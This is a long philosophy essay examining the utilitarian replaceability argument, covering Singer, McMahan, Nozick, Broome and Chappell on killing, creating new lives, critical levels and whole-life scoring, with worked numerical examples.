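The prior existence view doesn't easily explain what the second woman did wrong. Singer concluded that we must sometimes consider the lives of beings who will exist only if we create them. Once we do that, it is easy to go on to accept that a new pig's life can make up for the death of the old one.

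McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the two women don't support this step. Each woman will have one child whatever she does, and her choice only affects which child. Killing and replacing an animal is different, because it means creating someone instead of creating no one. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Both add 60 years of good life, but it is hard to believe that there is as much reason to create the new person as to save the 20-year-old. His argument seems right. Parfit's case is a serious problem for the prior existence view, but it doesn't show that a new life can make up for a death.

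Singer points out another problem for anyone who defends meat on the total view. If it is good to create happy animals, it is presumably good to have as many as the planet can hold, and mice need less room than people. The argument then favours eliminating almost everyone to make way for small, happy animals. Someone could reply that happy people are worth more than happy mice, but this is a reason to give up meat, because land can feed more people if they eat plants, except in some areas suitable only for pasture.

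### Animals that don't think about the future

Singer never wanted the argument to apply to all beings. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, he tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings that are conscious but not self-conscious, and the prior existence view to self-conscious beings, who are aware of themselves as existing over time. He dropped this idea in the second edition (1993). *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995) quotes the preface to that edition, where Singer says that preference utilitarianism distinguishes the two groups sharply enough for one theory to cover both.

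Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should satisfy preferences as far as possible, regardless of how much pleasure that brings. Most people want to go on living, and have plans that depend on it, so killing them thwarts some of their strongest preferences. A being with no idea of its own future has no such preferences. Singer compares its death to falling asleep. When it loses consciousness it expects nothing, and if it wakes it doesn't remember having existed before. If someone killed a group of such animals in their sleep and created the same number of new ones, then in terms of the animals' own awareness it would be as if the first group had woken up.

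The killing still prevents the pleasure the sleepers would have had. Singer counts this as an impersonal loss, meaning a loss of something good no matter whose life it is in, so an equal amount of pleasure in another animal makes up for it.

Much then depends on which animals have no preferences about the future. In a discussion published with Singer's chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen described a cow walking towards greener grass. Killing the cow before it gets there thwarts a desire it could satisfy only by staying alive, even if it has no concept of life or death. Singer accepted the point. He now thinks that animals differ by degrees in how far they look ahead, and that killing one that looks only a short way ahead is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing someone who looks further ahead.

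David Sztybel, another contributor, objected that a being can have an interest in its future without thinking about it. His example was a vet who gives a dog an anaesthetic because the vet can see it's good for the dog, though the dog has no idea what surgery involves. Singer replied that an animal in pain wants to escape the pain now, which is enough to justify the anaesthetic. If we say that an animal with no thought of tomorrow has an interest in being alive tomorrow, he asked, why not say that a merely possible animal has an interest in coming into existence?

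A fairly good answer is that the sleeping animal exists and will have the pleasant day tomorrow if nobody kills it, whereas a merely possible animal doesn't exist to miss out on one. Singer can deny that this difference matters morally, but then he needs a reason for calling the sleeping animal replaceable other than that it doesn't think about the future.

In 1979, the philosopher Michael Lockwood tested Singer's view by applying it to pets. He imagined a company that supplies families with puppies. When a family goes on holiday, the company takes the puppy back, painlessly kills it, and supplies a new one when the family comes home. Every puppy has a short, happy life that it would not have had without the company, and families don't have to pay for kennels. Most people, including those who eat lamb, would find this appalling.

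Singer could reply that dogs do have preferences about the future, and in the discussion with Sztybel he insists that he never denied it. That gives the puppies some protection, but the company could switch to an equally charming animal that never looks ahead. A total utilitarian could also say that keeping the puppies alive and breeding others as well would be better, but this isn't possible if families will only pay for puppies they can hand back. The calculation is then the same as for the pig in the sty. On the total view, reasons for killing matter only through their effects, even if convenience seems a worse reason than hunger.

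Singer imagines a human case in which parents have a clone made of each new baby, genetically modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily, apart from other people, until someone painlessly kills them to transplant their organs into the people they were copied from. The fees pay for more clones. Someone could adapt Leslie Stephen's argument and say that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs. Singer says it's hard to accept the argument for meat but reject it for clones, unless one favours human beings simply because of their species.

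He applies the same reasoning to actual infants. As McMahan recounts, Singer had accepted by 1985 that if some animals are replaceable, so are human beings at a similar mental level, and people vilified him for saying this about fetuses and newborn babies. Others will reject the argument for animals too because of this implication.

McMahan accepts a more limited version. Many people think that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and of poor quality, the pregnant woman has a reason to have an abortion and conceive another child. He argues that anyone who thinks this about a fetus late in pregnancy should also think it about a premature baby who is less developed than the fetus.

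### Hart's objection

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, argued that preference utilitarianism doesn't protect persons either. A preference utilitarian wants to maximise the satisfaction of preferences and lets other people's preferences outweigh even someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace that person's, couldn't outweigh it too. Someone could kill a person who wants to live and create another whose equally strong desire to live is satisfied.

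Singer replied that satisfying an existing preference is different from creating one in order to satisfy it. If you are thirsty, you have a reason to drink, but you don't normally have a reason to make yourself thirsty just because water is plentiful. He suggested thinking of each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels.

Suppose the victim's preferences about the future are worth 100 units. Killing the victim leaves a debit of 100. Creating a new person with preferences worth 100 adds another debit of 100, and satisfying all of those preferences cancels only that second debit. The total is still minus 100, and would be even if the new person's preferences were worth 1,000. The debit view also helps with the case of Parfit's second woman, whose child will probably have more unsatisfied preferences than the child she could have had by waiting.

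Nobody satisfies all their preferences. If someone's preferences are worth 1,000 units and 990 units' worth are satisfied, their life leaves a debit of 10, and by the ledger alone it would have been better if they had never been born. Singer recognized this problem, and in the third edition he added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences and might include pleasure, love, friendship and knowledge. A world full of people with rich lives can then be better than a world with no sentient life, despite its debits.

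McMahan argues that this addition makes persons replaceable again. We can put the argument in symbols. Let $d$ be the debit that a typical new person leaves, $g$ the preference-independent value in that person's life, and $w$ the rate at which such value makes up for debits. On Singer's view, creating the person is acceptable only if the surplus

$$s = wg - d$$

is not negative. If ordinary happy lives are good overall, $s$ is positive. Now let $D$ be everything lost by killing someone, including the thwarted desire to live. Creating $n$ new people outweighs the killing whenever

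$$ns > D.$$

If each new person adds 2 units and the killing subtracts 1,000, then 501 new people outweigh the killing. Singer could avoid this conclusion by saying that no amount of preference-independent value can make up for a thwarted preference. But then it can't make up for the debits in an ordinary life either, so having children would be wrong.

I think this is more than a technical difficulty in an unusual theory, since Singer had already conceded much of it in the discussion of his chapter. He said there that the debit view rules out replacing a being with one whose life is equally good, but doesn't show that it is wrong to kill a being to replace it with one whose life is *much* better, as happens with the happier replacements.

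McMahan also rejects the debit view as an account of what is good for people. It may fit thirst, which matters only if you are going to stay alive. But some desires, such as the desire to write a book or raise a child, give people a reason to go on living. If satisfying these desires only cancelled a debit, preference satisfaction could make a person's life less bad but never good.

In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), Singer says that he began to question preference utilitarianism around the time the manuscript of the third edition was due. He gives this as his excuse for the awkward combination, and says that McMahan ably shows the difficulties it got him into. Singer moved to hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, while writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek.

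Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes that book's frank statement about killing. For a hedonist, self-awareness has no intrinsic significance. Killing a human being is usually worse than killing an animal because it causes more grief to those close to the victim and more fear in others. Killing everyone at once would remove these side effects. Zuolo argues that neither of Singer's theories can rule out killing people in secret. Delon agrees that persons are replaceable on Singer's new view, but less easily than simpler beings, because persons' lives are richer and their deaths have more side effects.

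So Hart was right about the main point. McMahan adds that the change from preferences to pleasure doesn't affect replaceability, which depends on whether the theory gives us a reason to create well-being by creating new beings. If it does, persons are replaceable under both theories; otherwise, no being is replaceable.

On McMahan's own, non-utilitarian view, the strength of a being's interest in a future good depends on how great the good is and how closely the being is connected psychologically to its future self. Newborn babies and simple animals have only weak psychological connections to their future selves, so their interest in continuing to live is weak, and a better life for someone else can outweigh it when only one of them can live. Persons have a much stronger interest in continuing to live. McMahan also thinks there is more reason to satisfy an existing being's interest in a good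 than to produce the same good by creating someone new.

Even that isn't enough, because a large enough number of new people could outweigh one person's interest. McMahan therefore adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, so he can only say that replacing a person is never permissible in practice. He grants that utilitarians who give existing preferences priority over impersonal value could also say that replacing a person is unlikely ever to be permissible in practice. But without the constraint, they must accept that it would be permissible if it were the only way to create a large enough number of well-off people, or even animals.

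### Refusing to count the replacement

A utilitarian who finds this unacceptable can go back to the prior existence view. Tatjana Višak defends a version of it in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013). As Delon explains it, an animal that never exists has no well-being, so existing can't be better for it than not existing. Breeding a new pig therefore gives the new pig no benefit that could offset what the old one lost. On this view, utilitarians should make the animals that exist as happy as possible, but they have no duty to create more happy animals. The view revives Salt's second reply, and it protects pigs whether or not they think about the future.

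The other side answers that if existence can be good for a pig, it must be better for the pig than never existing. Višak's side can reply that a life can be good for the animal that lives it without being better for that animal than the alternative. This reply isn't obviously wrong, but a more serious problem is that the same reasoning seems to leave no objection to breeding an animal that will only suffer, apart from the effects on others.

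The verdict also depends on when we apply the view. Suppose a farmer is deciding in January whether to breed a litter of piglets and slaughter them in December. In January the piglets don't exist, and whether they ever will depends on the decision, so their lives and deaths don't count. In December they do exist, and killing them would deprive them of years of good life. Under this view, the farmer may therefore adopt the plan in January but must not carry out its last step. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because the first is about the whole sequence and the second is about one act in it.

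### What the killing itself brings about

Miguel also assesses the killing separately, without relying on the prior existence view. He allows that the new animal's well-being counts, but denies that it counts in favour of the killing.

Miguel starts with a lynx that escaped from an animal park in Wales and was shot in November 2017. He imagines that another lynx was born at the park straight afterwards, with a life at least as good as the one the first lynx lost. This restores total wellbeing but doesn't justify the shooting, because the new lynx would have been born anyway. A utilitarian can excuse a killing by pointing to a new life only if that life is at least as good as what the victim lost, the killing brought it about, and there was no better option, such as keeping both animals.

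Other writers have assumed that replacement on a farm meets the second condition. Miguel denies this, proposing that the consequences of a sequence of actions can't be consequences of the individual actions in it. Killing a pig doesn't produce another pig. Someone has to mate a sow and take care of the piglets. The new pig's life is a consequence of the killing together with these acts, so under this restriction it is not a consequence of the killing. In the sty, the killing therefore counts as a loss of 45 units for the first pig, and the lives of the nine pigs that follow don't count in its favor. Killing the hundred islanders would likewise count as a loss of 32,000 units, with nothing added for the successors' lives, if somebody still had to bring the successors to the island.

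Miguel thinks this lets act-utilitarians reject the replaceability argument without giving up hedonism, maximisation or the total view. Ingmar Persson made a similar suggestion in a 2017 book, saying that raising good lives can't compensate for ending them because a single act can end a life but not raise one. Miguel says Persson doesn't explain why the number of acts should matter, and offers the restriction as a step towards an explanation.

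Miguel gives two reasons to accept the restriction apart from its use against the replaceability argument. The first is about other people's decisions. Suppose you save someone's life, but a stranger had decided to kill somebody else if you succeeded. If that killing counts as a consequence of your rescue, the rescue may have been wrong. Miguel finds this absurd, because people could then make any act right or wrong just by deciding to respond to it in a certain way.

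The second reason is that the restriction helps with two other objections to consequentialism. One concerns how much of what follows an act we may include in its description. If Jones lies to a murderer and this saves a life, we could describe the act as telling a lie or as saving a life, so it is unclear whether we are judging it by a rule or by its consequences. On Miguel's view, Jones deceived the murderer, but whether a life was saved also depended on what the murderer did next. The other objection is that we can't know the distant effects of our acts. Someone who spares a pregnant woman may be sparing the ancestor of a terrible dictator. Under the restriction, the dictator's crimes aren't consequences of sparing her, so we don't need to know about them to judge the act.

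The restriction goes too far, although these results are attractive. Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeper that he is going to shoot his neighbour, and the shopkeeper sells him a gun. The neighbour's death results from the sale and the shooting together. Under the restriction, the death is therefore not a consequence of the sale, so it gives a utilitarian no reason against selling the gun. The stranger's threat in Miguel's example seems irrelevant partly because you couldn't have known about it. If the stranger had announced it beforehand, a utilitarian would surely have to take it into account.

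The restriction also has to handle single acts that both kill and create. Miguel considers a button that starts a machine that kills one animal and raises another on its own. Pressing the button is one act, so the new life seems to be a consequence of that act after all. He replies that someone had to set up the machine, so the new life is a consequence of both setting it up and pressing the button, and the restriction still applies.

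But someone also had to make and load the gun that shot the lynx. If earlier preparations turn an act into part of a sequence, then the lynx's death is a consequence of making, loading and firing the gun, not of firing it alone. The restriction would then exclude the death from the assessment as well as the new life. If earlier preparations don't count, pressing the button does create the second animal, and the replaceability argument applies to pressing it. Miguel needs a reason to treat the machine differently from the gun, and it's hard to see what that could be.

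In a case without the machine, a valley has just enough winter grazing for its deer. A hunter painlessly kills one, and the next year a fawn is born that would not otherwise have existed. Nobody breeds it or looks after it. Miguel allows the unplanned effects of an act to count. In his example, it can be permissible to push someone if the push happens to move them out of the path of a bullet. So the fawn's life presumably counts in favour of the hunter's shot. It is then permissible for the hunter to kill a deer but not for the farmer to kill a pig, even if the victims lose equally, the replacements gain equally, and the only difference is that the farmer has more work to do afterwards.

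Someone who defends replacement could also assess the whole sequence of acts rather than the killing alone. Hare did this when he asked whether the whole process of raising animals and killing them does more harm than good. Miguel grants that the new animal's life is a consequence of the sequence. He replies that his target was standard act-utilitarianism, which assesses single acts, and that anyone who wants to assess sequences has more to explain. People can't usually choose a sequence that includes other people's acts. And even if the sequence has good results overall, one impermissible act in it might make the whole sequence wrong.

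The first reply doesn't help the pig on a farm that one person runs, because that farmer can choose the whole sequence, from mating the sow to slaughtering her offspring. The second reply needs an independent reason to think that the killing is impermissible, and surgery shows how difficult it is to get one from the restriction. A surgeon's cut by itself only does harm. The patient recovers because the surgeon then removes the tumour and closes the wound. On the restriction, the recovery is not a consequence of the cut, so a utilitarian who assesses each act separately has to call the cut wrong. A utilitarian can avoid this by assessing the operation as a whole, but then has to assess the farmer's sequence as a whole too, and the next pig's life counts again.

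## Killing one person and creating a happier one

Total utilitarianism permits replacement even with only one victim and one successor. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked whether you may kill someone if you immediately create another person who will be as happy as the victim would have been over the rest of their life. He pointed out that this changes neither the total happiness nor its distribution.

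One reply is that a ban on murder stops people from worrying about being killed. Nozick wondered what a utilitarian would say they are worried about. If replacing someone with a happier person is no loss, the worry is irrational, and it would be odd to base the ban on it. He concluded that utilitarians need to supplement their theory, and suspected that the supplement might become the main theory. His own view includes side constraints, which are limits on how anyone may treat a person that a higher total of happiness alone doesn't override.

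Nozick also considered a human version of the argument for raising animals to eat, in which a couple propose to have an extra child and kill it at age three. He answered that an existing person has claims even against parents who had the child in order to violate those claims. The newcomer in the swap would have such claims too. The total view, though, would allow someone to kill the newcomer the next day and create a happier person, just as it allowed the first killing.

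Suppose Ruth is 40 and has had 8 units of well-being a year since birth. If nobody kills her, she will live another 40 years at the same level, for a lifetime total of 640 units. If someone painlessly kills her today and creates a new person who lives for 40 years at level 8, each of them has 320 units, and the total is again 640. Suppose also that Ruth has no friends or family and that nobody else ever finds out about the killing.

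### Why separate moments can't tell the difference

Nozick was right that the distribution stays the same, but only if we look at one moment at a time. At every moment of the 80 years, one person is alive, at level 8. Across whole lives, the distribution changes from one life of 640 units to two lives of 320.

In *The value of living longer*, John Broome calls the assumption behind the moment-by-moment method separability of times. Under this assumption, we can value the state of the world at each time without knowing anything about other times, and these values together determine how good the whole history is. Broome compares two populations, each of which always contains exactly two people at the same constant level of wellbeing. People in one population live twice as long as people in the other. Births and deaths happen together at midnight, so the number of people never changes. The populations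 are equally well off at any given time, so if times are separable, they are equally good overall. Broome thinks this is surely wrong, because living longer is good.

His argument also applies to methods other than adding up the values of the moments. Someone could multiply the values, give later moments less weight, or give the worst ones more. Ruth's survival and her replacement would still get the same score, because every moment has the same value in both.

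This won't persuade anyone who already thinks the swap is harmless. Broome calls their position separatism. A separatist cares about each piece of well-being but not about which pieces belong to the same person. Broome calls this an extreme version of Derek Parfit's view that personal identity doesn't matter, and grants that a philosopher might find arguments for it. He rejects it because he finds it implausible, so his case depends on the intuition that it is better for someone to go on living than for a new person to take their place.

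That intuition may have limits. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, quotes two examples from Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004). We think it better to save a baby than to let her die and have her parents replace her with another. But Broome isn't sure we would think it better to give a 100-year-old another 100 years than to have a new person live for 100 years. MacLean thinks that living longer usually adds nothing to the value of a life that is already full, however much the person would enjoy the extra years. He would save the baby because of her potential, and because we don't kill people to make room for others. Killing Ruth would be wrong at either 40 or 85, but if MacLean is right, a newcomer might fully make up for her death at 85 and would not at 40.

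Someone who wants to keep valuing moments separately could make the value of each moment in a life depend on how long that life is. A moment in an 80-year life would then be worth more than a moment in a 40-year life. Broome shows that this fails when lives differ in length. Two people are always alive in each of his populations. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, one of the two people is always living a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The two lifespans always add up to four years in both populations, so every moment gets the same score. But over six years, the first population contains six people and the second contains eight. The method counts people with long lives more often because they are present at more moments.

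The philosopher Iwao Hirose has suggested recording a loss at the moment of death, equal to the years the person could still have had. In a 2020 talk, *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome objects that this counts the loss twice, because those years are already missing from the total.

### Scoring whole lives

The alternative is to work out how good each life is as a whole and then combine the lives. Broome's talk gives another reason to do this. In one population, some people spend their whole lives at level 1 and others at level 2. In another, everybody spends the first half of life at level 1 and the second half at level 2. We can arrange the births so that both populations always have one person at each level, but some people have better lives than others only in the first population.

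Once we have a total for each life, we can choose a function $f$ that turns it into a score, and then add the scores. Let $a$ be the well-being Ruth has already had, $r$ what she would have if she lived on, and $b$ the newcomer's lifetime total. Killing and replacing her gets the higher score whenever

$$f(a) + f(b) > f(a + r).$$

For Ruth, $a$ and $r$ are both 320. The table's last column gives the level at which a newcomer who lives 40 years exactly makes up for her death.

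| Score for a life of $x$ units | Ruth lives to 80 | Ruth and the newcomer each live 40 years at level 8 | Newcomer's break-even level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 640 | 640 | 8 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 25.3 | 35.8 | 1.4 |
| $x^2/1{,}000$ | 409.6 | 204.8 | 13.9 |
| $x - 100$ | 540 | 440 | 10.5 |

The square root grows more and more slowly, so a unit adds more to the score in a life that contains little. This is a simple form of prioritarianism. When the same two people exist either way, it favours equality. Two lives of 320 units score 35.8, while lives of 480 and 160 score 34.6. But it makes replacement look far better than plain addition does. Ruth has already had 320 units, so her next 320 add only 7.4. Someone who doesn't exist yet in effect counts as the worst-off person of all, because they start from nothing and their first few units get full weight. The newcomer therefore needs only 55 units,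 spread over 40 years, to make up for everything Ruth loses.

*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* makes a similar point about larger groups, using a phrase of Ingmar Persson's. Ten people at 49 units each are plausibly better than five at 100 and five with nothing, but much less plausibly better than five at 100 when nobody else exists. Summing the square roots gives 70 to 50 in favour of the ten in both comparisons, because a person with nothing and a person who never exists both add zero.

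Squaring has the opposite effects. Ruth's survival now scores twice as much as the two shorter lives, and the newcomer needs to be at almost level 14 to make up for her death. But squaring also favours inequality, which isn't really what people have in mind when they object to killing Ruth. If Ruth and a neighbour would both have lives of 320 units, taking 160 from the neighbour raises the score as long as Ruth gains at least 104. Nor does squaring favour long lives in themselves, since 40 years at level 16 score the same as 80 years at level 8.

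We can favour both equality and Ruth's survival by subtracting a fixed amount for each life. If we take the square root of each life's well-being and then subtract 12, Ruth's long life scores 13.3 and the two short lives together score 11.8. When the same people exist either way, the subtraction doesn't affect the ranking, so the score still favours equality. Subtracting 12 sets a critical level of 144 units, or 18 years at level 8, which a new life's total well-being must exceed for its existence to count as an improvement.

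Broome calls this the neutral level. According to Garrett Cullity's review of *Weighing Lives*, Broome values a population's lives by adding up the amounts by which each person's lifetime well-being exceeds that level. The last row of the table sets the level at 100. Ruth's existence has already subtracted 100 units from the total, and creating the newcomer subtracts another 100. In his talk, Broome suggests spreading this subtraction over the time it takes an infant to become a person. That would help explain why many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than the death of a baby. It would also make a baby easier to replace than Ruth, because the full 100 units would not yet have been subtracted for the baby.

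One problem with the neutral level is that creating a life of 90 units makes the world worse, even though that life may be well worth living. Another, which Cullity points out, is that for any number of people who suffer atrociously, it would be worse to have some larger number living just below the neutral level.

Whatever $f$ we choose, killing Ruth can score higher than letting her live. If the newcomer's whole life would be as good as Ruth's would have been, then $f(b)$ equals $f(a + r)$, and killing her scores higher by $f(a)$, the score of her first 40 years. With squaring, for example, a newcomer at level 16 scores 409.6, the same as Ruth would have scored by living to 80, and Ruth's first 40 years add 102.4.

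This doesn't work if a life that ends at 40 is worth nothing, or less than nothing. That isn't always absurd, because a life may be worth more or less than the sum of its moments. David Velleman says in *Well-Being and Time* that most people would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if every moment in one matches an equally good moment in the other. Cullity's example is Nelson Mandela, whose life was better for him because he triumphed over his years on Robben Island. If he had died in prison, he would have lost the triumph as well as the later years. But Ruth's first 40 years were good, and it is hard to believe that killing her would make them worthless.

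### People as containers

Critics often blame results like these on what John Rawls described as utilitarianism's failure to "take seriously the distinction between persons". Singer's receptacle metaphor for animals expresses a similar worry.

In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2015) defends utilitarianism against several versions of this objection. According to one version, utilitarians care about pleasure but not about the people who feel it. Chappell imagines a utilitarian who relieves Bob's agony only because she wants less agony in the world. She would still want to get rid of his pain if she came to believe it was good for him. Chappell finds this attitude perverse but says utilitarians don't have to share it. They can hold that pleasure matters because it is good for the person who feels it, and relieve Bob's pain for his sake.

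A harder objection to answer is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell describes Connie, who has enough antivenom for one of two poisoned people. Saving either would produce the same total well-being, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks she is making a deep moral mistake. Her only basic desire is to maximise the total, so she values each person's well-being only as part of it. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's well-being. She would feel torn between the two victims and regret the death of the one she couldn't save. On this view, which Chappell calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, a benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another without cancelling it.

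Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the view Chappell rejects is a straw man. Lazar argues that a total just is everyone's well-being taken together, so it makes little sense to value the total for its own sake and each person's well-being only as a means. An example in *Value Receptacles* suggests that it does make sense. Chappell is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, because he wants that sort of pleasure and doesn't care which foot it comes from. Connie similarly wants well-being and doesn't care which person has it.

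In *Equal vs identical value*, Chappell (2009) admitted to thinking of chickens roughly as mere instruments to total animal welfare, but denied that utilitarians must think of people this way. When a reader suggested that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles, Chappell agreed.

So Chappell's reply doesn't make it wrong to kill Ruth. If someone with all the separate desires he recommends killed her and created a newcomer at level 9, Ruth would lose 320 units and the newcomer would have 360. The killer would regret Ruth's death for her own sake but kill her anyway. Connie would do the same without regret. The two killers differ in their attitudes, and perhaps in their characters, but on a total utilitarian view they both do the right thing.

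Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts. In *Saving lives vs creating lives*, he says the strongest objection to total utilitarianism is that it risks treating killing someone like failing to create someone.

Chappell also suggests in *Value Receptacles* that death is bad partly because it thwarts people's plans and projects. Counting that loss could change the verdict, but if the loss has a fixed size, a happy enough newcomer would still outweigh it, as with the interrupted projects on the island.

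Chappell says that we can want Ruth to live for her own sake, but that before the newcomer exists, we can want the newcomer to exist only "for the sake of the world, perhaps", because there is nobody yet for whose sake we could want it. A utilitarian could also build on this by giving more weight to what we want for Ruth's sake, which would change verdicts as well as attitudes. Chappell leaves open whether we should favour existing people in this way, but he thinks that respecting the separateness of persons doesn't require it.

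### When lightning kills her

The presence of a killer may be distracting us. One commenter imagined a case in which nobody does the killing: lightning kills someone, and a happier person pops out of a rock. The commenter thought it would have been better if the lightning had missed, even if nobody could have prevented the strike without also preventing the happier person from appearing.

Suppose a neighbour can put up a lightning rod that will save Ruth, but if the rod goes up, the newcomer, who would live at level 9, will never exist. Nobody kills anyone either way. If replacement is wrong only because it involves killing, and the happier outcome is otherwise better, the neighbour has no reason to put up the rod and some reason not to. Most people would surely put it up, and would think badly of a neighbour who first asked how happy the newcomer would be.

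Perhaps they would do so because they think we have a duty to rescue people, which is also a rule about acts. We can set that duty aside by removing the neighbour too, so that nobody could have done anything and we only hear about the lightning afterwards. Many people would probably still be sorry, all things considered, that it happened. But this reaction is weaker evidence, because we can easily imagine what Ruth has lost, while we know the newcomer only as a number.

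If the swap still seems a loss when lightning kills Ruth, then killing her is wrong partly because she loses something the newcomer doesn't make up for, and not only because of the act itself. With a newcomer at level 9, squaring and the neutral level count this swap as a loss, while plain addition and the square root count it as a gain. Chappell's point about thwarted plans also applies, since lightning would end Ruth's plans just as a murderer would.

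But if the newcomer would live at level 30, we might be glad on balance about the lightning and still think that nobody may kill Ruth to get the same result. Our objection to killing her would then rest only on a rule against killing.

### A brain overwritten at every step

To score whole lives, we need to know when one life continues and when another begins. In a 2012 online discussion of utilitarianism, a commenter described a case where this is less obvious. A computer simulates the brain of a reasonably happy person. At each step, it calculates the brain's next state from the current one and stores the result in a separate part of memory. The two parts then swap roles, and the computer writes the following state over the old one.

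The commenter argued that we are sacrificing the old state for the new one. If we do this to maximise value, the new state must be worth more, so the person's well-being would have to rise at every step. It might also be right to erase one simulated person to make room for a backup of a much older one, whose value has had longer to grow.

Another reader replied that value may belong to processes, which take time, rather than to instants. This seems right, because if a happy instant had value by itself, freezing the simulation at that instant would be as good as letting it run, even though the person would never have another thought. Overwriting a state also doesn't undo an experience that has already happened, so a score for the whole history still includes it.

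The commenter asked what counts as a process. If calculating the next state is enough, the computer could repeatedly calculate the same state from the same earlier one, and this would apparently be as good as letting the person's life go on. The other reader said that running extra calculations from a backup might count as creating more people, but that this is a disputed question in the philosophy of mind and no special problem for utilitarians.

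However we answer it, counting processes doesn't yet identify a loss when one person is replaced by another. The computer could simulate Ruth for 40 years and then a different, equally happy person for another 40. Each second of the new simulation is a process as good as a second of Ruth's would have been. To find a loss, we have to count the 80 years as one life if Ruth is there throughout and as two if she isn't.

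In a case from Elliott Thornley, someone can create either Tut*, who will live a good life, or Bukayo, an entirely new person who will live a slightly better one. On the total view, it is better to create Bukayo. On critical-level views, it is better to create Tut* if this would resume the life of an earlier person, Tut, and better to create Bukayo if it wouldn't. Now suppose the computer changes Ruth's simulated brain slightly at each step until somebody else is there. On a critical-level view, we have to subtract the critical level for a new life somewhere along the way, perhaps a little at each step, as Broome does for infants.

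## Paying for births instead of saving lives

A donor can face the same trade-off without any killing. Chappell asks whether funding fertility treatment is an adequate substitute for funding bed nets to protect people from malaria. Total utilitarianism seems to imply that it is, as long as the births add as much well-being as the rescues. Chappell thinks we have much stronger reasons to save a young child than to cause an extra child to exist, and most donors would surely agree.

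In practice, a total utilitarian has other reasons to buy the nets. Malaria is a painful way to die, parents grieve, and an early death wastes much of what a family has put into raising a child. To test the theory itself, we need a case without these differences.

Suppose that Ruth, still 40 and still without friends or family, lives where malaria is common. She has had 320 units of well-being and will have another 320 if she survives. A donor can afford either a net that will save her or fertility treatment for a couple whose child will live for 80 years at level 9, a total of 720 units. The couple will be equally happy either way. The child's birth doesn't depend on Ruth's death, but the budget forces a choice between the two lives, as the limit of 100 places did on the island. Under total utilitarianism, paying for the birth is better by 720 − 320 = 400 units, so the donor ought to let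 Ruth die.

Perhaps her death is also bad in itself, because it thwarts her plans. Chappell thinks there is a limit to how bad this can be. He finds it hard to believe that it would be better never to have lived a happy life, however short, just because it ended in a painless death. He imagines a society that grows babies in artificial wombs, where some fetuses die painlessly almost as soon as they become sentient. If death were terrible in itself, the society should perhaps spend money on detecting these fetuses and aborting them before they become sentient, even if it saved fewer lives as a result. Chappell doubts that this could ever be a priority.

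If he is right, Ruth's thwarted plans can't count for more than the 320 units she has already had, because otherwise her life as a whole would not have been worth living. Her death is then a loss of at most 640 units, which is less than the 720 the child adds.

### Raising the price of a new life

A critical level makes new lives count for less. If it is 500 units, the child adds only 220 and Ruth's death takes away 320, so paying for the birth is worse by 100 and the donor should buy the net. But if the child's life would be worth 900 units, it adds 400, and paying for the birth is better by 80. Two children at 720 units each would also outweigh Ruth's death, since together they add 440.

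We could raise the critical level further, but at 500 it already counts against creating someone who would live happily at level 8 until age 60, because that life totals 480 units.

Some philosophers avoid this result by using a range of critical levels instead of a single one. Adding a life above the range makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good as before either. One way to apply this to the donor's choice is to count an outcome as better only if it is better at every critical level in the range. With a range from 0 to 500, paying for the birth is 400 units better at a critical level of 0 and 100 units worse at 500, so neither choice is better. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the donor should let Ruth die or that the donor should save her. Saving her is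 better only if the child's life would be worth less than 320 units, and paying for the birth is better only if it would be worth more than 820.

The average view, which ranks populations by average lifetime well-being, works like a critical level that moves with the average. In a large population with an average of 600 units, saving Ruth raises the average as much as creating someone with a life worth 920, so the donor should buy the net. If the average is 300, saving her raises it only as much as creating someone with a life worth 620, so the donor should pay for the birth. Strangely, this makes people easier to replace when the population is worse off on average.

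### Extra weight for people who exist

Chappell proposes combining total utilitarianism with a concern for particular people. On his view, we have an impersonal reason to add well-being to the world, whoever has it, and a person-directed reason to help people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Both reasons support saving Ruth, but only the first supports creating the child.

Let $w$ be the extra weight that the second reason gives to each unit of Ruth's well-being. The donor should save her if

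$$(1+w)\times 320 > 720,$$

which is true only if $w$ is greater than 1.25. If the child's life would be worth 900 units, $w$ has to be greater than about 1.81.

Chappell doesn't claim to know how large the weight should be. A reader suggested asking what share of the value of saving a life is impersonal, which is $1/(1+w)$. Chappell said he would be most comfortable with a share of around 0.5, but was very uncertain and could easily be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.5, $w$ is 1 and saving Ruth counts for 640 units, so the donor should still pay for the birth. At 0.2, $w$ is 4 and saving her counts for 1,600, which is more than two such children would add but less than three.

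Chappell's preferred weight isn't enough to favour saving Ruth here, because the new child would have more than twice as much well-being as Ruth stands to lose. This isn't a problem for his view. In his original case, a young child and a new baby have about the same to gain, so any extra weight favours the child who exists.

The same reader doubted even that. Suppose you can either use an instant artificial womb to give a baby to a woman who wants one, or save another woman's newborn from a painless death. If both women would be equally happy, the reader saw little or no reason to prefer saving the newborn, and thought many people would rather make two new babies than save one.

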